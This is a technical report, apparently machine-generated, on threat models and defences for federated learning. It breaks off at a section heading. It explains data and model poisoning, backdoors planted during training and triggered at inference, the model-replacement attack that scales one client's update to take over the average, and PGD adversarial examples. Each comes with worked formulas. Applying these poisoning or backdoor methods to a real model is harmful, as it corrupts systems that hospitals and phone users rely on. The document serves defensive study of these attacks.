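# Threat models for collaborative learning: attackers during training, attackers at inference, and which defences suffice

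## How collaborative learning works and how it is defended

In collaborative learning, several parties train or use a machine learning model together while each keeps its own data. Google and Apple use it to improve phone keyboards without collecting everything people type. Hospitals use it to train on medical records and banks use it to detect fraud, where confidentiality prevents them from sharing a database. The main form is federated learning, in which a central server coordinates many participants, called clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. The clients send the server changes to the model, but not their data. In other forms there is no server, and clients exchange models directly with their neighbours.

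Any of these parties may be hostile, and the others can hardly check because no party sees another's data. Whether a defence is good enough therefore depends on the threat model, which states an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and timing. Timing matters a great deal when the attacker wants the model to give wrong answers. A train-time attacker corrupts data or messages during training, while an inference-time attacker leaves training alone and tampers with inputs or answers once the model is in use. Defences also act at particular times, so one that limits a participant's influence on the model during training may not help against a doctored photograph submitted after the model is deployed.

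### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual sequence. The server picks some clients, such as phones that are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi, and sends them the current model. Each client trains that model on its own data. The server then combines the results to update the shared model and starts again.

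Federated averaging, the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, specifies how the clients train and how the server combines. Write $w$ for the model's parameters, the long list of numbers that determines its behaviour. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ examples and computes its average error on them, $F_k(w)$. It then moves its copy of the parameters a little way in the direction that reduces the error:

$$w^k \leftarrow w^k - \eta \nabla F_k(w^k)$$

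Here $\nabla F_k$ is the gradient, which points towards greater error, and $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. A client may repeat this step many times before it reports back. The server then takes an average in which clients with more data count for more:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples across all the clients taking part.

Suppose the model has a single parameter, currently 1.00, the learning rate is 0.1, and each client takes one step. Client A has 100 examples and a gradient of 2, so it moves to 0.80. Client B has 300 examples and a gradient of −1, so it moves to 1.10. Client C has 600 examples and a gradient of 0.5, so it moves to 0.95. Weighting each result by the client's share of the 1,000 examples gives a new shared value of 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 1.10 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.98. Training a real model involves the same calculation for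 each of its millions of parameters.

McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two separately trained digit-recognition networks fails badly when they start from different random values. When both start from the same values, the average does better on the full training set than either original network. Federated averaging gives every client the same starting values in each round. It also lets clients take many local steps between averages, which requires 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds than averaging after every gradient. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the algorithm and its variants remain among the most popular in practice.

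### Phones, organisations and pooled predictions

Federations vary widely in size. A cross-silo federation joins a few organisations, typically 2 to 100 according to Avent and colleagues, and most of them take part in every round. A cross-device federation could in principle include up to ten billion consumer devices, and the server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 of them for each round. A given phone may contribute only once.

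*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 35.5 million devices were available at some point during a 38-day run in which Google trained a Japanese keyboard model. Each of the 3,000 rounds used 6,500 devices, about one in 5,500. In total, 8.5 million devices contributed, each to a little over two rounds on average. With equal weights, one phone in such a round supplies about 0.015% of the average, while one hospital among ten supplies 10% in every round. A defence that assumes hostile clients are a tiny minority therefore assumes something very different in each setting.

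Parties can also cooperate without a shared model. In collaborative inference, each party trains its own model alone, and the group combines only the predictions. For example, three hospitals might run their own classifiers on the same X-ray, get pneumonia probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and report the average, 0.7. Because the parties share no training updates that could be averaged or inspected, any defence has to be in the separate models or in the rule that combines their predictions. Collaborative inference is less common than shared training. For images and text, Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor (2026), in *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data*, find that participants generally exchange parameters during training and then make predictions locally. Participants need to exchange information at inference when each holds one piece of a connected graph, such as a social network.

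### Tools that limit influence during training

A single contribution can move a plain average by any amount. If client A in the example above reports 50 instead of its honest result of 0.80, the shared parameter jumps from 0.98 to 5.90. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of outliers. The simplest is the median, which is 1.10 for the values 50, 1.10 and 0.95. The trimmed mean discards the extremes before averaging, and Krum selects an update that lies close to many of the others. All three rules discard information even when every client is honest. For example, the median of the three honest results is 0.95 instead of 0.98, and it ignores how much data each client holds.

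Norm clipping leaves the average in place and limits the size of what goes into it. The server looks at each client's update $\Delta$, the difference between the model it sent out and the one it got back, and shrinks any update longer than a threshold $C$:

$$\Delta \leftarrow \frac{\Delta}{\max(1, \|\Delta\|_2 / C)}$$

Clipping leaves updates of length at most $C$ unchanged and shortens longer ones to length $C$ without changing their direction. With a threshold of 0.2, client A's false update of +49 shrinks to +0.2, and the shared parameter ends at 1.02, close to the honest 0.98. Clipping does not weaken a harmful update whose length is already within the threshold.

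Differential privacy (DP) grew out of a different worry, that a finished model might reveal the records behind it. It limits how much the presence of one record can change the probabilities of the possible results. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, give the usual training method, DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. At each step the algorithm draws a random group of about $L$ examples, computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each, clips every one to length $C$, and adds random noise from a normal distribution to the sum:

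$$\bar g_i = \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \|g_i\|_2/C)}, \qquad \tilde g = \frac{1}{L}\Big(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\Big)$$

Training then takes an ordinary gradient descent step using $\tilde g$. Clipping caps how much any example can contribute, and noise scaled to that cap, $\sigma C$, hides whether the example was included.

Two numbers express the strength of the guarantee. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $d$ and $d'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

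$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(d') \in S] + \delta$$

If an outcome has a 1% chance when one patient's record is absent, including the record can raise that chance to at most 2.7% with $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 7$, the multiplier is about 1,100, so the formal bound permits almost any increase. The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for the bound to fail, preferably below one over the number of records. In an example from Abadi and colleagues, training with $\sigma = 4$ for 10,000 steps that each sample 1% of the data gives $\varepsilon \approx 1.26$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

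The protected unit can also be a whole participant. The server then clips each client's complete update, as in norm clipping, and adds noise to the aggregate. Daly and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google had launched more than thirty keyboard models with device-level guarantees, at $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69. Those guarantees depend on the server adding the noise honestly. The noise often reduces accuracy, and the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes significant losses and strong sensitivity to settings such as the clipping threshold. Computing a gradient for each example also makes training slow. The cap on each record's influence also limits how much a poisoned record can affect the model, though the degree of protection depends on how many records an attacker controls.

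### Tools that change the model's response to inputs

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a trained model misclassify it. The standard way of finding one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as a yardstick for attacks that use gradients. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the error; PGD holds the parameters $\theta$ fixed and adjusts the input $x$, whose correct label is $y$, to increase the error $\mathcal{L}$:

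$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction in which each pixel should move, and $\alpha$ is the size of the move. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes, and the projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the nearest permitted point whenever a step takes it outside that set. *Can collaborative learning be private, robust and scalable?* (Usynin, Klause and colleagues, 2022) uses ten steps of 2/255 and limits the total change to each pixel to 8/255, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. A pixel that moves the same way every time reaches its limit after four steps and stays there.

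Adversarial training turns the attack into a lesson. During training the algorithm generates such examples against the current model, attaches the correct labels, and trains on them. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{r \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x + r, y) \Big]$$

The inner part searches for the worst permitted change $r$ to each input, and the outer part searches for parameters that keep the error low even under that change. If the outer search succeeded, no permitted change would fool the model. However, PGD only approximates the inner search, and the method does not aim to protect against changes outside $\mathcal{S}$. Avent and colleagues describe further practical difficulties in federated settings. Adversarial training needs many passes over the data, but a phone's examples may enter training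 only a few times. Generating each adversarial example also takes extra computation on the device, and engineers must choose $\mathcal{S}$ without looking at the data.

Quantisation was first used to compress models. A model normally stores each parameter as a 32-bit floating-point number. 8-bit quantisation replaces it with a whole number between −128 and 127 and a shared scale $s$, so that $w \approx s \cdot \mathrm{round}(w/s)$. With a scale of 0.02, a parameter of 0.137 becomes the integer 7, which represents 0.14. Usynin and colleagues quantised the parameters and intermediate values of two trained image classifiers, tuning the scales on a public validation set. The models shrank by 74.4% and 76.6%, and accuracy stayed within 1% of the original. Quantisation also counts as a defence because rounding to coarser values may remove the effect of a small change to the input, so that an attacker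 needs a larger one.

### Secure aggregation and the updates it hides

Data kept on the device can still leak through model updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model with a separate parameter for each word. Only the words a person has recently typed produce non-zero entries in that person's update, so anyone who reads the update can list them. Secure aggregation gives the server only the total of the users' updates, which is all it needs.

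Every pair of clients $u$ and $v$ agrees on a random mask, which one adds and the other subtracts, so $p_{u,v} = -p_{v,u}$. Each client sends its private value $x_u$ under all its masks, with arithmetic that wraps around at some number $R$:

$$y_u = x_u + \sum_v p_{u,v} \pmod R$$

Let $R$ be 100 and let three clients hold 4, 7 and 5. The first and second clients share a mask of 30, the first and third share −12, and the second and third share 41. The first client sends the server 4 + 30 − 12 = 22, the second sends 7 − 30 + 41 = 18, and the third sends 5 + 12 − 41 = −24, which wraps around to 76. Each message looks random, but their sum is 116, which wraps around to 16, the true total.

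In practice, phones drop out and leave masks that no longer cancel. Clients therefore give one another encrypted fragments of their secrets, so that enough remaining clients can together reconstruct a missing client's masks. A second mask stops the server from exposing a client's update by falsely claiming that the client dropped out. The protocol tolerates the loss of a third of the clients. For 1,024 users with about a million 16-bit values each, it needs 1.73 times the traffic of sending the values openly. In a later variant, SecAgg+, each client shares masks with only a few others, which cuts the server's total communication from the order of $N^2$ to $N \log N$ for $N$ clients, according to *DisAgg* (2026). Both versions work on whole numbers, so clients must first round their updates, which is separate from quantising the finished model.

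If the third client submits 60 instead of 5, its message becomes 60 + 12 − 41 = 31, and the server adds 22, 18 and 31 to get 71, the correct sum of 4, 7 and 60. With the raw values, the server could have taken the median, 7, and the 60 would have done little harm. The median of the masked messages is 22, which is meaningless. Masks cancel when the server adds the messages, but medians, trimmed means and Krum require sorting or comparing individual updates. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) notes that designers of robust rules mostly assumed access to raw or lightly processed updates. Masking that hides updates from a curious server can therefore also prevent an honest server from limiting the harm a hostile client does.

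This conflict is between particular tools, and parts of it can be avoided. Norm clipping is the least affected, because each client can clip its own update and attach a range proof, which shows cryptographically that the hidden update respects the limit. Avent and colleagues still regarded efficient proofs of this kind as a research problem, and they pointed to a method that approximates the geometric median, a robust rule, with a handful of secure sums. Another approach lets the server compute the distances between hidden updates, drop the outliers and add up the rest. According to *FORTA* (2025), when the cryptography for this approach uses wrap-around arithmetic, a small number range risks reconstruction errors and a large one makes the protocol inefficient. In August 2026, *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*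 (2026) still called combining robustness guarantees, privacy and low communication a paramount challenge.

Google's older system collected gradients and used secure aggregation to limit what the server could observe. In its newer system, which Daly and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper, phones upload encrypted training data, and only published programs running inside trusted execution environments (sealed areas of server hardware) can decrypt it. Google built this system for privacy and easier scheduling. But because these programs process each contribution unencrypted, they could in principle also clip or compare contributions without showing them to the operator. Everyone involved has to trust the hardware, and current versions have known weaknesses that affect their security guarantees.

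## How surveys and standards define an attacker

Each of these tools works against only some attackers, so choosing one starts with describing the attacker. Researchers were writing such descriptions for machine learning ten years before federated learning was named. In 2006, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues proposed a taxonomy of attacks in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, with spam filters and intrusion detectors in mind. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues developed the taxonomy further in *The Security of Machine Learning* and used it to guide attacks on SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter.

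The taxonomy has three axes. Influence separates causative attacks, which alter the training data, from exploratory attacks, which exploit mistakes the trained model makes. Security violation separates integrity attacks, in which the system accepts harmful items, from availability attacks, which usually cause so many false alarms that the system becomes unusable. Specificity separates targeted attacks on a particular instance from indiscriminate ones. A spammer who rewords one message until the filter accepts it is making an exploratory, targeted attack on integrity. A spammer who gets ordinary words into the filter's examples of spam, so that the filter blocks genuine mail, is making a causative, indiscriminate attack on availability.

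Causative and exploratory attackers are close to what researchers now call train-time and inference-time attackers. Threat models for federated learning need more detail, because a participant watches the model develop, contributes to it repeatedly and may have accomplices. Later authors have added that detail in different ways. In *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) found the literature fragmented, with fewer than half of the earlier surveys offering a structured taxonomy of attacks or defences.

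### What the attacker wants

Dmitrii Usynin, Georgios Kaissis and their co-authors use the term utility-oriented adversary for someone who wants to damage the model, where utility means how well the model does its job. Their 2021 review, *Adversarial interference and its mitigations in privacy-preserving collaborative machine learning*, already distinguishes undermining a system's utility from divulging confidential information. In *Zen and the art of model adaptation* (2022), Usynin, Rueckert and colleagues described backdoor insertion as a utility-oriented attack and observed that encryption that protects participants' inputs can leave a federation open to such attacks. Usynin and colleagues later applied the term to the adversary in their study of private, robust and scalable learning. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also divides threats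 by whether they harm utility or privacy.

A utility-oriented adversary may have any of three goals. General degradation lowers accuracy on inputs of every kind. A targeted error makes the model wrong about inputs the attacker has chosen, such as one patient's scan. A backdoor is an error planted during training that appears only on chosen inputs, often ones that carry a mark, or trigger. Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Federated Learning Threats*, give the example of a face recognition system that controls a house door. One backdoor makes it admit five particular unauthorised people, and another makes it admit anyone wearing a polka-dot bow.

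A backdoor can work reliably while barely changing a model's overall accuracy. If a model classifies 950 of 1,000 scans correctly and a backdoor spoils five of those, accuracy falls only from 95% to 94.5%, even though the backdoor worked every time. Avent and colleagues also describe attackers' goals as a continuum rather than distinct categories, since an attacker might ruin the model for everyone except a small group of clients, or target a feature that turns out to be present in every test image.

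The names for attackers' goals vary considerably. *Robust and Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats both general degradation and backdoors as threats to integrity. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the March 2025 edition of the voluntary standard vocabulary published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It classes general degradation as a breakdown of availability, because users lose reliable service, and reserves integrity for attacks that produce the predictions the attacker wants.

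| Scheme | Stages covered | Term for general degradation | Term for a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avent and colleagues | Training and inference | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
| Guo and colleagues | Training only | Compromise, a threat to integrity | Backdoor, a threat to integrity |
| Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues | Training and inference | Untargeted attack | Targeted or backdoor attack |
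| Li and colleagues | Six, from client selection to public use | Harm to utility | Harm to utility |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Training and deployment | Availability breakdown | Integrity violation |

A claim that a defence "protects integrity" may therefore concern missed spam, the whole behaviour of a model, or only the errors an attacker chose. "Targeted" is also ambiguous. Avent and colleagues point out that in research on adversarial examples, a targeted attack forces a particular wrong answer, such as "bird" for a picture of a car, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. Both kinds can aim at a single picture.

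### What the attacker can see and change

An attacker's knowledge is what it can see, and its access is what it can change. Vassilev and colleagues list five capabilities: control over the training data, the model, the test inputs and the source code, and the ability to query the model. They also describe a restriction, the label limit, under which an attacker can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels.

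Most authors describe an attacker's knowledge as white-box, grey-box or black-box, but they define these terms differently. For Vassilev and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, while a grey-box attacker knows the model's parameters but has not seen the training data. Avent and colleagues require only that a white-box attacker can inspect the parameters, and they call an attacker with an out-of-date copy a "stale whitebox" attacker. Li and colleagues use grey-box for an attacker who sees the model at a particular point, possibly in the past. They consider this the usual case in federated learning, since clients receive the model to train it.

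Under these definitions, an attacking hospital that takes part in every round but never sees another hospital's records is white-box for Avent and colleagues and grey-box for Vassilev and colleagues. The difference affects how widely a test result applies, because a defence that withstood attackers who could read the parameters has not necessarily been tested against one who could also read everyone's data.

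Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues found the three boxes too coarse for federated learning and listed what each party normally holds. A client has the shared model, its own locally trained version and its own data. The server has the shared model after each round, the clients' individual models or gradients, and the identities of the participating clients. An outsider may have only the model's answers. Defences change what each party holds. Secure aggregation, for example, hides individual updates from the server.

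The attacker may also know which defence is in place. Li and colleagues record whether the attacker knows the server's aggregation rule, because an attacker who knows it can craft an update that the rule will accept. In *Zen and the art of model adaptation*, Usynin and colleagues criticised earlier studies for putting the adversary at a disadvantage in their tests. The adversary often did not know that a defence existed and so tried only basic attacks. Good results from such a test are weak evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who knows how it works.

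An attacker's position determines much of what it knows. In a federation of two, either client can subtract its own update from the total and recover the other's. With three or more, it can recover only the combined contribution of the others, and an attacker who wants individual updates generally needs access to the server. A hostile server can also change the model. Avent and colleagues leave this case out of their discussion of attacks on performance, because methods for proving that a server trained the model correctly look much the same in federated learning as in an ordinary data centre. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues expect outsiders mainly to eavesdrop, while Li and colleagues also count intercepting and altering messages as a threat to utility.

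The number of attackers matters too. Avent and colleagues distinguish clients who coordinate within one round from clients who pass information to accomplices in later rounds. One person may also pose as many clients (a Sybil attack) and so gain far more influence than a single phone has in a cross-device federation.

Many schemes also classify attackers by whether they follow the protocol. An honest-but-curious participant follows it and tries to learn from what it receives, while a malicious one interferes. Li and colleagues reject the related labels "passive" and "active" because, they argue, these describe phases of the process more than the attacker. In their account, a client can change its model at will during training but can only use the service before and after. The objection is persuasive for utility-oriented attackers, since someone who trains honestly for months and then submits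 doctored images fits neither label for the whole period.

### When and how often the attacker acts

Avent and colleagues divide attacks on performance into poisoning at training time and evasion at inference time. They argue that federated learning changes the threat most at training time, because the server cannot inspect the clients' data, whereas a deployed model works much like any other. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues use the same two periods but add that inference-time attackers may also collect information about the model's characteristics. Vassilev and colleagues also place both evasion and privacy attacks in the deployment stage.

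Most of this disagreement comes from scope, since Avent and colleagues had already put attacks on data in a separate chapter. Still, gathering information can help a utility-oriented attacker. In a transfer attack, someone who has learned enough about a hidden model to build a similar one prepares adversarial examples on the copy and tries them on the original.

Li and colleagues divide the service into six stages: selecting clients, sending out the model, local training, aggregation, paying rewards, and public use. These stages cover misconduct that a division into training and inference misses. For example, a client might exaggerate its computing power to be selected and then train poorly, so the model underperforms without any poisoning.

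Backdoor attacks can span both training and inference. Vassilev and colleagues call them the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, because the attacker trains the model to respond to a trigger and later adds that trigger to an input. But Avent and colleagues describe "semantic backdoors" that respond to something already in the picture. For example, an attacker could teach a model to label every green car as a bird, and would then not need to alter any test image. A defence that screens inputs for suspicious marks could miss this kind of backdoor even if it catches added triggers.

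Frequency matters most during training. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues distinguish a one-shot attack, made in a single round, from attacks that continue across many rounds. A client who returns every round can also adapt to what the model has become. A phone chosen only once has no such opportunity, but one round may be enough if the attacker exaggerates. With $n$ equally weighted clients, federated averaging amounts to

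$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(w^k_{t+1} - w_t\big)$$

Suppose the attacker wants the shared parameters to become $w^*$. It multiplies its intended change by $n$ and submits

$$w_t + n\,(w^* - w_t)$$

Near the end of training, the honest clients barely change the model, so their updates are close to zero and the average lands near the attacker's target, $w^*$. If three clients share a parameter of 0.98 and one wants it to be 0.50, that client submits 0.98 + 3 × (0.50 − 0.98) = −0.46. The other two submit 0.98, and the average is 0.50. This method, called model replacement, requires the attacker to know how many clients the server is averaging, though it may be possible to estimate the number by trying several values and watching the result. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues report experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in which backdoors planted in a nearly finished model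 lasted more rounds, because later training changed the model less.

### Two meanings of "inference attack"

In machine learning, inference usually means running a trained model on new inputs, but in privacy research it means deducing something from evidence. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018) uses "inference attacks" in the privacy sense, and the attack it describes takes place during training. The adversary is a participant who studies the model updates from each round and deduces properties of another participant's data, such as the ages of people in a set of photographs.

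Usynin and colleagues use "inference" in both senses in their study of private, robust and scalable learning. They write that adversarial training does not mitigate any inference attacks, meaning attempts to deduce facts about the training data. They also test it against inference-time attackers, who give doctored inputs to a trained model. Adversarial training is designed to help a model resist those inputs, not to protect the training data.

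Here, a privacy inference attack is an attempt to deduce facts about training data, either during training or afterwards, whereas an inference-time attacker tampers with the model's use. In *Zen and the art of model adaptation*, for instance, Usynin and colleagues reconstruct images from updates captured during training and also query a finished model to find out whether a particular record was in its training set.

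### One hostile hospital, described twice

Suppose three hospitals with equal amounts of data train a model to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays, and one of them is hostile. The attacker may be that hospital's management or an intruder who controls its computers. The table describes this attacker first as a train-time attacker and then as an inference-time attacker.

| Dimension | Train-time attacker | Inference-time attacker |
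|---|---|---|
| Goal | A backdoor: the model calls any X-ray with a small mark healthy | A targeted error: the model calls one sick patient's X-ray healthy |
| Timing | While the hospitals train the model | After the hospitals start using it |
| Position | Client | Former client, now a user |
| Access | Its own images, labels and model updates | The pixels of X-rays it sends to another hospital |
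| Knowledge | The shared model in each round, its own data and the number of participants | The finished model's parameters and its own data |
| Frequency | Up to every round, with changes of tactics | One X-ray or many, after any number of rehearsals on its own copy |
| Conduct | Malicious during training | Honest during training, malicious afterwards |
| Collusion | None | None |

The train-time description still covers two kinds of attack, data poisoning and model poisoning. If the hostile hospital only mislabels images and lets its software run normally, it is poisoning data. If it rewrites the update before sending it, it is poisoning the model and can use the multiplication described above. An intruder who can reach the image archive but not the training software can only poison data.

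An inference-time attacker uses the copy of the model it received during training, running projected gradient descent on it to alter an X-ray until the model gives the output the attacker wants. The server cannot prevent this by clipping or discarding updates, because the attack does not use one. During training, the attacker may have submitted exactly what an honest hospital would have, so inspecting the records of every round would not reveal it.

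If the three hospitals instead kept separate models and averaged their predictions, the same hospital would have a different form of access and could manipulate answers. In the earlier example, the three probabilities averaged 0.7. If the second hospital reported 0 instead of 0.8, the average would fall to 0.43, and a system that flags anything above 0.5 would miss the case.

### When a defence is sufficient

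Usynin and colleagues write that a combination of techniques can provide "sufficient protection" against utility-oriented adversaries, but they do not quantify "sufficient". Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a tolerable level of risk, saying that it depends on the application. Comparing defences requires something more exact, so this report uses the following working definition, which is not taken from any of these taxonomies.

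Let $A$ be the class of attacks that a threat model allows, and let $t$ be the largest acceptable loss of accuracy. Write $\mathrm{acc}_0$ for the accuracy of the undefended model when nobody attacks, and $\mathrm{acc}(D,a)$ for its accuracy with defence $D$ in place under attack $a$. The defence is sufficient for $A$ at tolerance $t$ if

$$\max_{a \in A}\big[\mathrm{acc}_0 - \mathrm{acc}(D,a)\big] \le t$$

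Measuring the loss of accuracy from the undefended model includes any loss caused by the defence itself. Otherwise a model that ignored the X-ray and always answered "healthy" would pass, because no attack could make it worse. For targeted errors and backdoors, both accuracies are measured on the inputs the attacker has chosen, since an average over all inputs would hide the damage. Where training involves randomness, both accuracies are averaged over repeated runs.

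Suppose the undefended model is 90% accurate and the hospitals accept a loss of up to 5 percentage points. If the threat model allows two attacks, which leave the defended model at 88% and 86%, the largest loss is 4 points and the defence is sufficient. If it also allows a third attack that leaves the model at 82%, the largest loss is 8 points and the defence is insufficient. Enlarging $A$ can never make an insufficient defence sufficient, because the maximum loss over a larger class is at least as high.

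A defence that suffices against one class of attackers also suffices against every class contained in it. Avent and colleagues point out that data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, because it always ends in an altered update. A defence that suffices against ten clients who may send anything therefore also suffices against ten clients with poisoned data. It may still fail against a hundred clients with poisoned data, because that class is not contained in the original one. This matters in practice because, as Avent and colleagues suggest, far more clients may be able to poison data than to manipulate updates directly, especially in cross-device federations.

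When neither class of attacks contains the other, success against one does not show that a defence stops the attacks found only in the other. For example, the hostile hospital can change updates but not a later patient's X-ray when it attacks during training, and the X-ray but not the updates when it attacks at inference. A server might limit the loss from every training attack to 3 points while a doctored X-ray still fools the model every time. Applying a result about one class to the other requires a separate argument about how the attacks are related. Avent and colleagues mention one by Wang and colleagues, who showed that if a model has adversarial examples, it can also have backdoors that use rare inputs.

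A defence that suffices against training attacks and inference attacks separately may not suffice against an attacker who combines them. Suppose a defence loses at most 3 points to any training attack and at most 4 to any inference attack. If the tolerance is 5 points, it is sufficient against an attacker who must choose between them. An attacker who can do both belongs to a larger class and may cause a combined loss much greater than 7 points. According to Avent and colleagues, this could happen if poisoning undermined adversarial training, so that the model was fooled by an altered input it would otherwise have resisted.

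### What evidence can say about the worst case

A taxonomy helps to specify $A$, but it doesn't show how large the maximum damage is. A proof can give an upper bound that, if its assumptions hold, covers every attack in the class, including attacks nobody has thought of. However, the bound may be far above the true maximum, and it does not apply to a system that breaks the assumptions. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine learning algorithms lack the information-theoretic security proofs found in cryptography, and that many defences are used because they appear to work.

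An experiment samples the class. If researchers try a set of attacks $S$ from $A$, and a proof gives an upper bound $U$, then

$$\max_{a \in S}\big[\mathrm{acc}_0 - \mathrm{acc}(D,a)\big] \;\le\; \max_{a \in A}\big[\mathrm{acc}_0 - \mathrm{acc}(D,a)\big] \;\le\; U$$

One attack that causes a loss above $t$ shows that the defence is insufficient in the tested system, but however many attacks fail, a better one may exist. If the worst tested attack causes a loss of 4 points, the proof guarantees a loss of at most 12, and the tolerance $t$ is 5, it is still unknown whether the defence is sufficient. Stronger attacks raise the lower bound on the worst-case loss, and sharper proofs reduce the upper bound.

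Researchers can also narrow $A$ to plausible attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues, for example, sort poisoning into eight threat models and ask which are realistic. A defence that failed against the wider class may suffice against the narrower one, but the value of that result depends on how strong the reasons are for excluding the other attacks.

Observing a deployed system reveals only the attacks that occurred and that someone detected. It provides valuable evidence of what attackers do, and a single documented successful attack can refute a claim that a defence suffices. A record with no attacks is much harder to interpret, since it may mean only that there were no attacks or that nobody detected them.

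## Proofs about attackers who corrupt training

Proving an upper bound on the damage from poisoning requires specifying exactly what the attacker can do. Most proofs about training use the Byzantine model, in which up to $f$ of the $n$ clients can send the server anything they like in every round. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport and colleagues on unreliable computers. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) applied the model to gradient descent. It assumes that the server is honest and that the hostile clients know its aggregation rule, see the honest clients' updates before sending their own, and coordinate with one another. The server may know how many clients could be hostile, but not which ones.

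Few real attackers have all these powers, but a bound that holds against every possible message also covers weaker attacks, such as data poisoning, on at most $f$ clients.

Plain averaging offers no such bound. Suppose four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for some parameter, and a hostile one sends −100. The honest average is 1.0, but the average of all five is −19.2. Blanchard and colleagues proved that the attacker can also choose exactly where the result lands. If the server computes any weighted sum $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ of the updates, with no weight equal to zero, client $n$ can make the result equal any $U$ by sending

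$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\Big)$$

With five equal weights, the attacker can bring the average to exactly −3 by sending −19. Model replacement, described earlier, works in the same way but relies on honest updates being close to zero. An attacker who sees the honest updates does not need to wait until they are. Changing the weights does not stop the attack unless the server gives the hostile client a weight of zero, which requires knowing which client is hostile.

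Dropping the highest and lowest values works much better. It leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average about 0.97. The result stays between 0.97 and 1.03 whatever number the hostile client sends.

### Measuring how far a rule can stray

To compare aggregation rules, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a measure called $(f,\kappa)$-robustness. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the updates, $S$ any group of $n-f$ clients, and $\bar x_S$ that group's average. A rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for every set of updates and every such group,

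$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2$$

The left side is the squared distance between the rule's output and the group's average. The right side is the group's variance multiplied by $\kappa$, the robustness coefficient. The inequality has to hold for every group because any of them might be the honest one. A small $\kappa$ means the output stays close to the honest average, relative to how much the honest clients disagree. If they agree exactly, the variance is zero and the rule must return their common value. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) applies the same definition to predictions.

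Allouah and colleagues proved that the trimmed mean, when it drops the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values of each parameter, is robust with

$$\kappa = \frac{6f}{n-2f}\Big(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\Big)$$

The proof uses the fact that a hostile value can survive the trimming only if it lies between honest values that the rule dropped at each end. One of those dropped values must be at least as far from the honest average as the hostile value is, so the spread of the honest values limits the harm. The constants come from counting the values that are in either the kept set or the honest set but not both, of which there are at most $3f$.

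In the example with five clients, $f=1$ and $\kappa = 2 \times 4/3 \approx 2.67$. The honest values have a variance of 0.005, so the squared error is at most 0.0133 and the error at most 0.115. The actual error was 0.033. The bound is looser because it must also hold for honest values that lead to larger errors.

The trimmed mean needs a value for $f$, and if that value is too low, hostile updates can remain in the average. If the client that sent 0.9 also turns hostile and sends −100, dropping one value from each end leaves −100, 1.0 and 1.0, whose average is −32.7. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by estimating each client's probability of being honest from the updates themselves. However, its robustness proof covers an ideal rule that searches every possible group of clients for the one with the least spread.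 That search is impractical, and the paper's algorithm only approximates it.

### Krum and the median

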